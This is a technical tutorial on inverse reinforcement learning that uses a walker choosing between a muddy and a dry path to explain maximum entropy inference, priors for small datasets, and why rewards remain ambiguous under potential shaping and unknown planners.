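# Inferring human preferences from a few demonstrations with inverse reinforcement learning: expressive reward models and the data they need

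## How does inverse reinforcement learning get a reward from observed actions?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what someone wants from a record of what they did. The methods represent what the person wants as a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that accumulates as much reward as possible.

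*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early and well-known use. Engineers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on the inferred reward until it could fly advanced manoeuvres. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) is a Google Maps model of which routes travellers prefer. Its builders fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%. Few people can supply that much data about their own preferences, and someone showing a robot how to clear a table may do it only three times.

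### A walker at a fork

Suppose someone walking home every evening comes to a fork where one path is short and muddy and the other is long and dry. An observer wants to know how much the walker minds mud.

The usual model for this problem is a Markov decision process. It has states (here the fork, a stile halfway along the dry path, and home) and actions (take the muddy path, take the dry path, carry on from the stile). Transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads to each possible next state. They depend only on the present state and the action, which is what "Markov" means. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that arrive later; on a walk this short it can be 1. The last part is the reward function, which the observer doesn't know.

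To make the reward learnable, the observer usually describes the world by features, measured properties from which the reward follows. Let one unit be five minutes. The muddy path then takes one unit of walking, all of it in mud. The dry path takes two units of walking and no mud. A linear reward puts a weight on each feature:

$$r = \theta_{\text{mud}} \times \text{mud} + \theta_{\text{walk}} \times \text{walking}$$

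A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions the person took in them, so each evening's walk is one demonstration. The Q-value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected discounted reward from taking it and acting well afterwards. It obeys a recursion that Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s:

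$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

An action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the best that can follow. At the fork, the muddy path has Q-value $\theta_{\text{mud}} + \theta_{\text{walk}}$ and the dry path has $2\theta_{\text{walk}}$. The gap between them, dry minus muddy, is

$$g = \theta_{\text{walk}} - \theta_{\text{mud}}$$

If $g$ is positive, five minutes of mud bother the walker more than five extra minutes on foot.

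### Where the problem comes from

In 1998, the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the general problem of finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of what it senses and a model of its physical surroundings. According to Arora and Doshi, he was partly motivated by wanting to build computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand.

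Control theorists had been working on a related problem for decades. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace the history to Kalman, who posed the inverse problem of optimal control in 1964 and solved it for a one-dimensional input. Economists separately developed dynamic discrete choice models to recover people's preferences from sequences of choices, such as buying and selling cars. Rawat and Rust show that these models ended up with nearly the same mathematics.

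Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first formulation as a Markov decision process in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They began by characterising every reward function under which a known policy is optimal. For a finite set of states, the condition is that for every alternative action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_a$ holds the transition probabilities under action $a$, and $a_1$ is the action the demonstrator takes. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the value of each state to someone who keeps behaving like the demonstrator. Multiplying it by the bracket on the left gives the difference in the expected value of the next state between taking $a_1$ and taking $a$. The condition therefore requires that switching to another action never leads to a higher expected value.

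A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, as do many others, so Ng and Russell added rules of thumb for choosing among them. Jordan Alexander explains in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) that they looked for the reward that makes the demonstrator's action better than the next best one by the largest margin, with a penalty on large rewards so that only a few states have a nonzero reward. The test and the rules of thumb are both linear, so a standard linear programme can find this reward.

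All this assumes that the demonstrator is exactly optimal, an assumption that is easily violated. Suppose the walker takes the dry path on nine evenings out of ten. An optimal walker would take both paths only if they were equally good, so we would have to infer $g = 0$ and ignore how much more often the walker chose the dry path. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) similarly argues that later margin-based methods struggle when no single reward makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This happens whenever the demonstrator is imperfect or the model leaves out something the demonstrator cares about. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still rates margin-based methods highly when one reward function stands out.

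### Why not just copy the actions?

Copying the person's actions is simpler than inferring a reward. An observer can train an ordinary classifier to predict the action from the state, without assuming that the person was optimising anything. This would be enough for a walker who meets the same fork every evening.

Inferring a reward is useful because the reward can still guide decisions after the environment changes. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If the council drains the muddy path, a copied policy still leads the long way round, because the walker always went that way. An observer who knows how the walker weighs mud against distance can work out that the short path is now better. Arora and Doshi credit the argument to Russell and add that even a small change in the environment's noise can make a learned policy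 unusable without making the reward any less useful.

Economists prefer structural models to summaries of past behaviour for the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, at rates that hardly varied, so there was no record of how Danes behave under a low tax. According to Rawat and Rust, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) recovered car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what people would do under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut emissions.

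This advantage depends on how accurate the inferred reward is, though. In a new situation, an agent that optimizes a wrong reward can do worse than one that copies the demonstrated actions.

### Matching feature totals

With a linear reward, the total reward of a walk is a weighted sum of its feature totals, which here are the amounts of mud and walking. Two policies with the same expected totals therefore earn the same expected reward under any weights, including the true weights, which are unknown.

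Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into an algorithm. Nine dry walks and one muddy one average 0.1 units of mud and 1.9 units of walking, and any policy with the same averages does exactly as well under the walker's own reward. They showed that their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance in a small number of iterations, even though it may never recover the expert's reward. This works very well for a robot that only has to perform a task, but it is less useful to an observer who wants to know the expert's preferences.

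Matching the totals also doesn't fully determine the behaviour. If there were a second dry path of the same length as the first, the totals would be the same however the nine dry walks were split between the two.

### Maximum entropy inference

Ziebart and colleagues used a principle from statistical physics to choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the constraints. Entropy, $-\sum p \log p$, measures how spread out a distribution is, so the chosen behaviour shows no preference beyond what the feature totals require. For example, the two equal dry paths get equal probability. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) also support the rule by citing a result that it keeps expected prediction loss as low as possible when an adversary can choose the true distribution from those that fit the data.

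When actions have certain outcomes, the rule gives a simple formula for the probability of a whole path $\zeta$ with feature totals $f_\zeta$:

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

$Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the numerators over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by $e$, about 2.7. The weights are Lagrange multipliers, which set how heavily the optimisation penalises missing each feature total, and they behave exactly like weights in a reward function.

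The 2008 paper extended its formula to random outcomes using an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. It weights each action by the average of the exponentiated rewards of the paths that begin with it. Suppose a third way home crosses a frozen pond. One time in ten the ice holds and the trip is worth 5; otherwise the walker falls in and it is worth −5. The dry path is always worth 1. The pond's weight is $0.1\,e^{5} + 0.9\,e^{-5} \approx 14.8$, against $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ for the dry path, so the model predicts that the walker steps onto the ice 85% of the time, even though crossing the pond is worth −4 on average.

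Gleave and Toyer illustrate the fault with their own example of a risky shortcut. Under the formula, the agent can effectively choose how a random event turns out, subject only to a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that outcome's probability. Ziebart's later version fixes this by maximising causal entropy, which counts the randomness in the person's choices, each conditioned on what the person knew at the time, and excludes the randomness of the world.

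The policy that maximises causal entropy while matching the feature totals satisfies three equations, the soft Bellman equations and the choice rule that goes with them:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s,a\right]$$

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(Q(s,a) - V(s)\right)$$

The first equation is Bellman's recursion again. The second replaces the maximum over actions with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is close to the maximum when one action is far better than the others and somewhat above it when several are about equal. The third turns values into action probabilities. When the number of steps is fixed, we can solve the equations backwards from the last step to the first. On the frozen pond, they give a Q-value of −4 for stepping onto the ice and 1 for the other action, so the predicted chance of stepping onto the ice falls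 below 1%.

### The soft choice model

The choice rule is a case of a more general assumption, that people choose an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, Q(s,a)\right)$$

This is the soft choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, and $\beta$ is its rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows they pick the better action more reliably. Choices depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so maximum entropy inference fixes $\beta$ at 1 and varies the scale of the reward instead.

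Gleave and Toyer treat the randomness as error, meaning that the person aims for reward but sometimes slips. Economists prefer to attribute it to things the person sees and the observer does not, such as new boots or a late dinner, which change the value of each path from evening to evening. Rawat and Rust show that if these hidden changes follow the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is the same formula. The tenth, muddy walk was a mistake on the first view and the right decision for that evening on the second. Counting choices alone cannot show which view is right, and real people depart from the formula in ways that neither view predicts.

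Methods also differ in which Q-value they use in the formula. Some early Bayesian methods used the ordinary Q-value, which assumes that the person acts optimally after the current choice. The soft equations assume that the person keeps choosing softly. The two agree at the walker's fork because it involves only one choice. They differ in an example from Ziebart and colleagues, where three equally good paths lead from A to B and two of them share their first leg. Ordinary Q-values are equal for the two possible first legs, so the path with its own first leg gets a probability of 50% and the other two get 25% each. Maximum entropy inference gives each path a third. The soft equations produce this result because a junction with two equally good ways forward is worth $\ln 2$, about 0.69, more than a junction with one. Whether people value extra options in this way is an empirical question.

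### From demonstrations to weights

The remaining task is to find the weights under which the demonstrations are most probable. The likelihood of the demonstrations is the product of the probabilities of all the actions in them. Its logarithm is a sum:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{\text{walks}} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = \sum_{\text{walks}} \sum_t \left[Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) - V_\theta(s_t)\right]$$

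The transition probabilities belong in the full likelihood too, but they do not depend on $\theta$, so they make no difference to which weights win. (With a discount below 1, each step's term also carries a factor $\gamma^t$.)

This sum simplifies because each Q-value contains the soft value of the next state, which cancels against the next term. For each walk, this leaves the total reward minus $V_\theta(s_0)$, the soft value of the starting point. Giving the observed walk more reward therefore raises its likelihood only if it doesn't raise the value of everything else the walker could have done by as much.

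To improve the weights one needs the slope of $L$. The slope of the first part is just the observed feature totals. The slope of $V_\theta(s_0)$ works out as the feature totals one would expect from a person following the current policy. Averaged over walks:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \text{observed feature totals} - \text{expected feature totals}$$

At the best weights, the average feature counts in the demonstrations equal those expected under the model, so maximizing the likelihood gives the same matching condition as Abbeel and Ng's method. The likelihood has a practical advantage over that condition because it still makes sense when the reward is not linear in the features, although Gleave and Toyer point out that the maximum entropy argument for it then no longer applies.

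They flag one more approximation, which matters for small data sets. The cancellation is exact only if the recorded transitions occur as often as the model predicts. This is nearly true for a large set of demonstrations, but it may not be for three crossings of an icy pond. The walker's fork involves no randomness, so the problem does not arise there.

### One update, worked through

Take the ten walks, nine dry and one muddy, with observed averages of 0.1 mud and 1.9 walking. Start with both weights at zero.

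1. Solve the soft Bellman equations backwards. Home is worth 0. The stile has a single action, worth $\theta_{\text{walk}} = 0$. At the fork both Q-values are 0, so $V = \ln(1 + 1) \approx 0.69$ and each path has probability $\exp(0 - 0.69) = 0.5$.
2. Run that policy forwards. Half the walks go through the mud, so the expected totals are 0.5 mud and $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.5$ walking.
3. Subtract. For mud, $0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4$. For walking, $1.9 - 1.5 = +0.4$.
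4. Move the weights in that direction. With a step size of 1 they become −0.4 for mud and +0.4 for walking.

The gap is now 0.8 and the predicted chance of a dry walk has risen from 50% to 69%. A second round moves each weight by another 0.21, which brings the gap to 1.22 and the chance to 77%. The steps shrink as the prediction nears 90%, where the updates stop.

For a single fork, we can calculate the same result more directly. Under the soft choice model, the chance of a dry walk is $1/(1 + e^{-\beta g})$, where $g$ is the value gap. Setting this to 0.9 gives $\beta g = \ln(0.9/0.1) = \ln 9$, so the gap is about 2.2 at $\beta = 1$ and about 1.1 at $\beta = 2$.

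The weights end at −1.1 for mud and +1.1 for walking, but weights of −3.2 and −1 have the same gap and fit the ten walks equally well. The first pair describes a walker who enjoys the extra distance, and the second describes one who dislikes both mud and walking. The updates reached the first pair only because the weights started at zero.

In a real problem, the first two steps take nearly all the computing time. There are too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards through the states to get the action probabilities, then forwards to count how often each state comes up. Every update involves solving a planning problem. Rawat and Rust note that, in the simplest form of such a calculation, the number of operations per sweep grows with the square of the number of states.

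The method worked at the scale of a city. The 2008 study followed 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks. It used a road network of more than 300,000 segments and 22 features describing properties such as road type, speed and turns. The researchers trained on a fifth of the usable trips, roughly 1,850, and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

| Model | Distance matched | Routes at least 90% matched |
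|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Soft choice on ordinary Q-values | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The gains over the other models were statistically significant but not large. Most of the improvement over the fastest-route baseline came from learning any preferences, and the last 1.5 points came from a better model of choice. With so many trips for 22 weights, the amount of data did not limit performance. The method is still used despite these modest gains. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same likelihood and changes only the form of the reward, basing it on a distance between a state's features and the learned parameters.

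### Three walks, and what the observer believed beforehand

If the observer sees three walks, all of them dry, the likelihood is the cube of the probability of a dry walk. It is 0.73 at a gap of 2.2 and 0.98 at a gap of 5, and it keeps rising as the gap grows. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is therefore infinite, which implies, from only three walks, that this person would never walk through mud.

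The standard remedy is to say in advance which gaps are plausible. The prior is a probability distribution over rewards before the demonstrations come in. The posterior is the distribution afterwards, and by Bayes' rule it is proportional to the likelihood times the prior:

$$P(R \mid \text{demonstrations}) \propto P(\text{demonstrations} \mid R)\, P(R)$$

This distribution differs from the maximum entropy one, though the two are easy to confuse. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes maximum entropy inference as finding a distribution over reward functions, but the formula it gives is a distribution over trajectories for one fixed set of weights. Maximising the likelihood yields a single best-fitting reward rather than a distribution over rewards.

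Let the prior on the gap be Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. The peak of the posterior is where the pull of the data balances the pull of the prior:

$$\frac{3}{1 + e^{g}} = \frac{g}{\sigma^2}$$

The left side is three times the predicted chance of a muddy walk, so it shrinks as the gap $g$ grows. The right side grows as the gap moves away from zero. The two sides are equal at $g \approx 0.88$ when $\sigma = 1$ and at about 4.2 when $\sigma = 10$. After seeing the same three walks, the observer with $\sigma = 1$ expects a muddy walk on 29 evenings in a hundred, while the observer with $\sigma = 10$ expects only one or two.

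| Walks | Dry walks | No prior | Prior with σ = 1 | Prior with σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | infinite | 0.88 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.20 | 1.24 | 2.17 |
| 100 | 90 | 2.20 | 1.99 | 2.19 |

By a hundred walks the choice of prior hardly matters. At three it decides most of the answer.

The wide prior makes a strong assumption about behaviour, although it looks neutral. With a standard deviation of 10, it puts about 77% of the probability on walkers who take the same path more than 95% of the time, while the narrow prior puts 0.3% on them. An observer who finds both figures implausible should pick a standard deviation in between. With three demonstrations, that choice deserves at least as much care as the fitting.

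A penalty on the weights can also act as a prior. Researchers often subtract a penalty proportional to the weights' absolute size to keep them from growing too large. The fitted weights are then the peak of a posterior, even if no one has specified a prior. Ziebart and colleagues note that the same penalty results from treating the observed feature totals as estimates and letting the model miss them by a bounded amount.

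### How to score an inferred reward

Arora and Doshi explain why comparing the inferred reward with the true one number by number is misleading. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so two rewards can have very different values but lead to the same best behaviour. Two rewards can also match in almost every state but differ in the one that matters. Counting the states where the resulting policies disagree has a similar flaw, because a single wrong action may ruin the task.

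They recommend comparing values instead. The expected value difference is the true reward a person would lose by following the policy derived from the inferred reward instead of the optimal policy:

$$\text{EVD} = V^{\pi^*}(s_0) - V^{\hat{\pi}}(s_0)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy derived from the inferred reward, and both values are calculated with the true reward. Arora and Doshi use the term inverse learning error for a similar measure that replaces $\pi^*$ with the expert's own policy. Both measures require the true reward, so researchers can compute them only in experiments where they wrote the reward themselves. With real taxi drivers, they have to test how well the inferred reward predicts the drivers' actions instead.

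A low score in the demonstration environment may be weak evidence that the inferred reward is right, since a policy that copies the demonstrations could earn it too. A transfer test therefore evaluates the reward in a new environment with no demonstrations.

The walker example shows how much the two results can differ. Suppose the true weights are −3.2 for mud and −1 for walking, and the observer has inferred −1.1 and +1.1 from the ten walks. At the original fork both rewards favour the dry path, so the expected value difference is zero. Then the council drains the mud. The short path is now worth −1 and the long one −2 under the true reward, but the inferred reward values them at 1.1 and 2.2. The observer therefore sends the walker along the long path, which loses 1 in true reward.

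## What can no number of demonstrations settle?

More walks past the same fork would not have prevented that mistake. After a million evenings, the observer would know the chance of a dry walk to within a tenth of a percentage point and the value gap almost exactly, but the true weights and the inferred ones would still fit the data equally well.

Each evening of watching reduces uncertainty about how often the walker takes the dry path, but not the ambiguity about which reward explains that frequency. To study this ambiguity on its own, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and all the transition probabilities. The observer could eventually learn both by counting actions and transitions, as long as every state keeps coming up. More demonstrations in the same environment therefore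 can't reveal anything about the reward that the observer couldn't already work out from this knowledge.

### Rewards that explain anything

Suppose the person is perfectly optimal. A reward that pays the same in every state then explains any behaviour at all, because every policy earns the same total. (Home has to pay the constant too, or a longer walk would collect more of it.)

Watching the person in other environments doesn't rule out a constant reward, which represents having no preferences. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone with no preferences may happen to act exactly like someone with strong ones, so an algorithm guaranteed to recognise the first person would get the second wrong. They therefore require an algorithm to identify only non-constant rewards. Cao and colleagues give another reward that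 always fits, which is positive for whichever action the person takes in each state and zero for all other actions.

Under the soft choice model, demonstrations can rule out the constant reward. A constant reward predicts that the walker takes each path half the time, and a walker who takes the dry path nine times in ten would soon refute that. The occasional muddy walk is useful because its frequency measures the size of the gap in reward between the two paths. If the walker always took the dry path, the demonstrations would show only that the gap is positive. For this reason, many of the results below assume soft choice.

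### Changing a reward without changing behaviour

Even under soft choice, very different rewards can produce the same policy. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, its potential, and change the reward for each step to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this change in 1999 under the name of potential shaping. The person gains the discounted potential of the state they enter and pays back the potential of the state they leave. Along a path, each potential that comes in at one step goes out at the next:

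$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

If the discount is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, or if the path ends in a state with potential zero, only the starting potential is left, so every path from the same start changes in value by the same amount. The new Q-values are $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Because $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, the best action and the soft choice probabilities don't change.

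The three states of the walk home are enough to show this. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the true weights are −3.2 for mud and −1 for walking, and being at home has a reward of zero. We then assign a potential of −10 to the stile and 0 to the fork and home.

| State and action | Next state | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, muddy path | Home | −4.2 | −4.2 |
| Fork, dry path | Stile | −1 | −10 |
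| Stile, carry on | Home | −1 | 9 |

The dry path has a Q-value of $-1 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -1.9$ under the true reward and $-10 + 0.9 \times 9 = -1.9$ under the shaped one. The muddy path is worth −4.2 under both, so both rewards predict that the walker takes the dry path 91% of the time. But the true reward describes someone who finds each leg of the dry path slightly tiresome, while the shaped reward describes someone who hates setting out on it and is delighted to leave the stile.

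Shaping also accounts for the difference between the two sets of weights that fitted the ten walks. With no discounting, potentials of −4.2 at the fork and −2.1 at the stile change the weights from −3.2 and −1 to −1.1 and +1.1.

### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. For a soft chooser, "optimal" means that the reward yields exactly the observed action probabilities. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) defines the set within a reward class, which is the set of rewards a method can represent. Enlarging the class can therefore add rewards to the feasible set but never remove them.

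For a perfectly optimal person, Ng and Russell's inequalities from the previous section mark out the set. For a soft chooser, Cao and colleagues found a formula for all of it. Take any function $v(s)$ of the state. Then

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

is the only reward that yields the policy $\pi$ and gives each state the soft value $v(s)$. The policy puts no restriction on $v$. Since the terms in $v$ have the same form as shaping with $\Phi = -v$, any two rewards in the set differ by shaping and by nothing else.

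Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, a reward is a list of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one, so one number per state remains free. The walk home has four state-action pairs, counting staying at home as one. The policy fixes one number, the gap at the fork, and leaves three free.

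Economists knew of this result long before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits it to both Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work on dynamic discrete choice and Cao and colleagues. Two rewards that produce the same policy also produce the same distribution of data, so no estimator can tell them apart. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

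The usual approach is to add a condition that picks one reward from the set. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, proposes favouring rewards that are sparse or have low rank as matrices. The chosen reward is correct only if the person's actual reward meets the condition.

The ambiguity can also go beyond shaping. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that the restriction to shaping depends on the entropy term in the soft model and fails when a safety rule limits what the person may do. For example, suppose someone chooses between actions worth 0 and 2. Without a rule, they would take the better action 88% of the time, but a rule caps this at 75%. Any reward above 2 for the better action would produce the same behaviour, and an observer who doesn't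 know about the rule would infer a gap of $\ln 3$, about 1.1, instead of 2.

### A second discount factor or a second environment

Cao and colleagues trace the whole difficulty to the way a Q-value combines immediate and later reward. Their second theorem shows how to separate the two. An observer who sees soft choices made for the same reward under two different discount factors, or under sufficiently different transition probabilities, can recover that reward up to an added constant.

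Suppose the walker is impatient for a month, with a discount factor of 0.5. The true reward now gives a gap of $-1 - 0.5 + 4.2 = 2.7$, so the walker should take the dry path 94% of the time. The shaped reward gives a gap of $-10 + 4.5 + 4.2 = -1.3$, which lowers that to 21%. Watching the walker for a few evenings would be enough to tell the two rewards apart. The true reward's gaps under the two discount factors, 2.3 and 2.7, are also enough to solve for the reward at the stile, which is −1.

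The observer learns that the dry path's first leg is worth 3.2 more than the muddy path, but still can't tell what either is worth, because the walker never chooses whether to come to the fork. The "sufficiently different" condition is meant to exclude such cases by requiring that adding a constant be the only change to the reward that counts as shaping in both settings.

The theorem also assumes that the observer knows both discount factors and the rationality coefficient. These are hard to know about a person, so later work has mostly varied the environment instead of the discount factor.

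If the policies are known exactly, a yes-or-no test on the rank of a matrix determines whether two environments differ enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper shows why this test is too lenient for real data. Two environments could share the same two states, with a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other. In the first environment, the person's actions don't affect where they go next, and in the second they have a very slight effect. The pair passes the test however slight the effect. But the person acts at random in the first environment and nearly at random in the second, so the negative of the true reward fits their behavior perfectly in the first and almost perfectly in the second.

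In a third environment, the person's action in the rewarded state determines whether they stay there. A soft chooser stays 66% of the time with the true reward and 36% of the time with the inferred reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the test with an angle $\theta$ that measures how differently shaping works in the two environments. Their bound on the transfer error is proportional to $1/\sin^2(\theta/2)$, so it grows too large to be useful as the environments become more alike. Even when two environments are enough to settle a question in principle, doing so may therefore take more demonstrations than anyone could realistically collect.

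### Choosing where to watch

Amin and Singh separate two reasons why a reward stays unknown. Representational unidentifiability covers the harmless changes already described, adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number. Experimental unidentifiability arises when several rewards fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in other environments. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose the environments can remove this second kind by choosing them well.

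Their proof gives the experimenter complete control over the transitions and assumes a perfectly optimal person whose reward depends only on the state. It works like this:

1. Put the states in pairs and let the person either stay in a state or switch to its partner. Each choice shows which of the two they prefer. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and repeating it with the losers finds the worst.
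2. For each remaining state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$.
3. Adjust $\alpha$ by repeated halving until the person is close to indifferent. That value places the state on a scale from worst to best.

The observer can test many states at once in one environment, so the number of environments needed grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ for $d$ states and accuracy $\varepsilon$. For 100 states and an accuracy of 1%, about 21 are enough. But the observer has to see what the person would do in every state of every environment, which takes far more than 21 demonstrations.

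They also tried a more limited experimenter, who can only add walls to a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best result from a single maze still got some square's reward wrong by more than 5. After 25 mazes picked at random, the largest error was 0.97. An algorithm that picked each maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible reduced it to 0.27.

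Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bring this closer to ordinary demonstrations. Their simulated expert is a soft chooser and supplies one trajectory per request. The algorithm asks for the environment expected to reveal most about the poorly known parts of the reward. Given 100 random mazes, it needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case loss that took 100 when it simply went through the mazes in turn. (The variant that did this skips the warm-up on which their proof relies. With the warm-up, the algorithm caught up after about 60 trajectories.)

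It often selected mazes in which walls blocked off every goal. A soft chooser moves at random in such a maze, which shows that the reachable squares are all worth the same.

### When the leftover ambiguity does harm

The ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, because every reward in the feasible set leads to the same behaviour. Suppose the council then builds a footbridge, so that the first leg of the dry path leads straight home. Under the true reward, the dry path is now worth −1 and the muddy path −4.2, but the shaped reward in the table gives the dry path −10. An observer who relies on the shaped reward sends the walker through the mud, which loses 3.2 in true reward.

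This is consistent with a theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, restated in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that rewards that differ by shaping have the same optimal policies under any transitions. The theorem holds if one recalculates the shaping term for the new destination. The footbridge leads home, where the potential is 0, so the recalculated reward would be −1 again. But the observer's table lists the reward for taking the dry path as −10, which was calculated for the old destination.

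Giving each destination its own reward wouldn't help either. Nobody could get home from the fork in one dry leg before, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that the reward for an impossible transition can take any value without affecting behaviour, so demonstrations can't reveal it.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 paper shows that an inferred reward must match the true reward up to a constant to guarantee the right behaviour after every small change in the transitions and under any safety limits. Their 2024 paper shows that, if a small loss is acceptable, a reward inferred from a single environment does transfer to environments that are similar enough.

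Villin and colleagues split the loss in a new environment into two parts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is at most

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{N} + g_\perp B^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $d_U$ is the number of independent directions in the reward that the training environments can reveal. The effective dimension $d_\star$ grows with the noise in the demonstrations. $B$ limits the size of the reward weights, and $g_\perp$ measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that no training environment reveals. More demonstrations shrink the first term but do not change the second.

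The second term can be large enough to cancel the advantage of inferring a reward. Villin and colleagues tested several methods on 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations each. When all the demonstrations came from one environment, the inferred reward had a worst-case loss of 0.24, compared with 0.20 for copying the expert's actions. Actively choosing the training environments reduced the loss to 0.13. The argument that rewards transfer better than copied behaviour therefore holds only if the demonstrations come from environments that reveal the parts of the reward that will matter later.

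Variety helps, but one environment can also be more informative than another. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with the same features and different layouts. Even unlimited feedback in the first grid doesn't rule out rewards that fail in the second, while a reward learned in the second works in both.

An observer can also reduce the ambiguity by restricting the reward class. If the reward depends only on mud and walking, the two legs of the dry path must have the same reward, which excludes the reward of −10 and 9. A line of weights still fits. If the observer also knows from another source that walking has a reward of −1 per unit, the evening walks determine the weight on mud. A more flexible reward model removes these restrictions and allows the excluded rewards again, and extra demonstrations from the same environment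 can't rule them out.

### If the person's way of planning is unknown too

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the person turns preferences into actions, whether perfectly or by soft choice. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ completely and looks for a pair with $p(R) = \pi$.

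Any reward at all can be part of such a pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs $\pi$ regardless. Three of the pairs they construct fit any person whatsoever:

| Reward | Planner | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | Always outputs the observed policy | Wants nothing |
| 1 for each action the person takes, 0 for the others | Picks the highest immediate reward | Wants exactly what they do |
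| −1 for each action the person takes, 0 for the others | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Wants to avoid everything they do |

Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged. In the soft choice model, reversing the planner means changing the sign of $\beta$. A walker with a gap of 2.3 in favour of the dry path and $\beta = 1$ acts just like one with a gap of 2.3 in favour of the muddy path and $\beta = -1$. No number of new environments can resolve this ambiguity, unlike the one from shaping, because the reversed walker makes the same choices in all of them.

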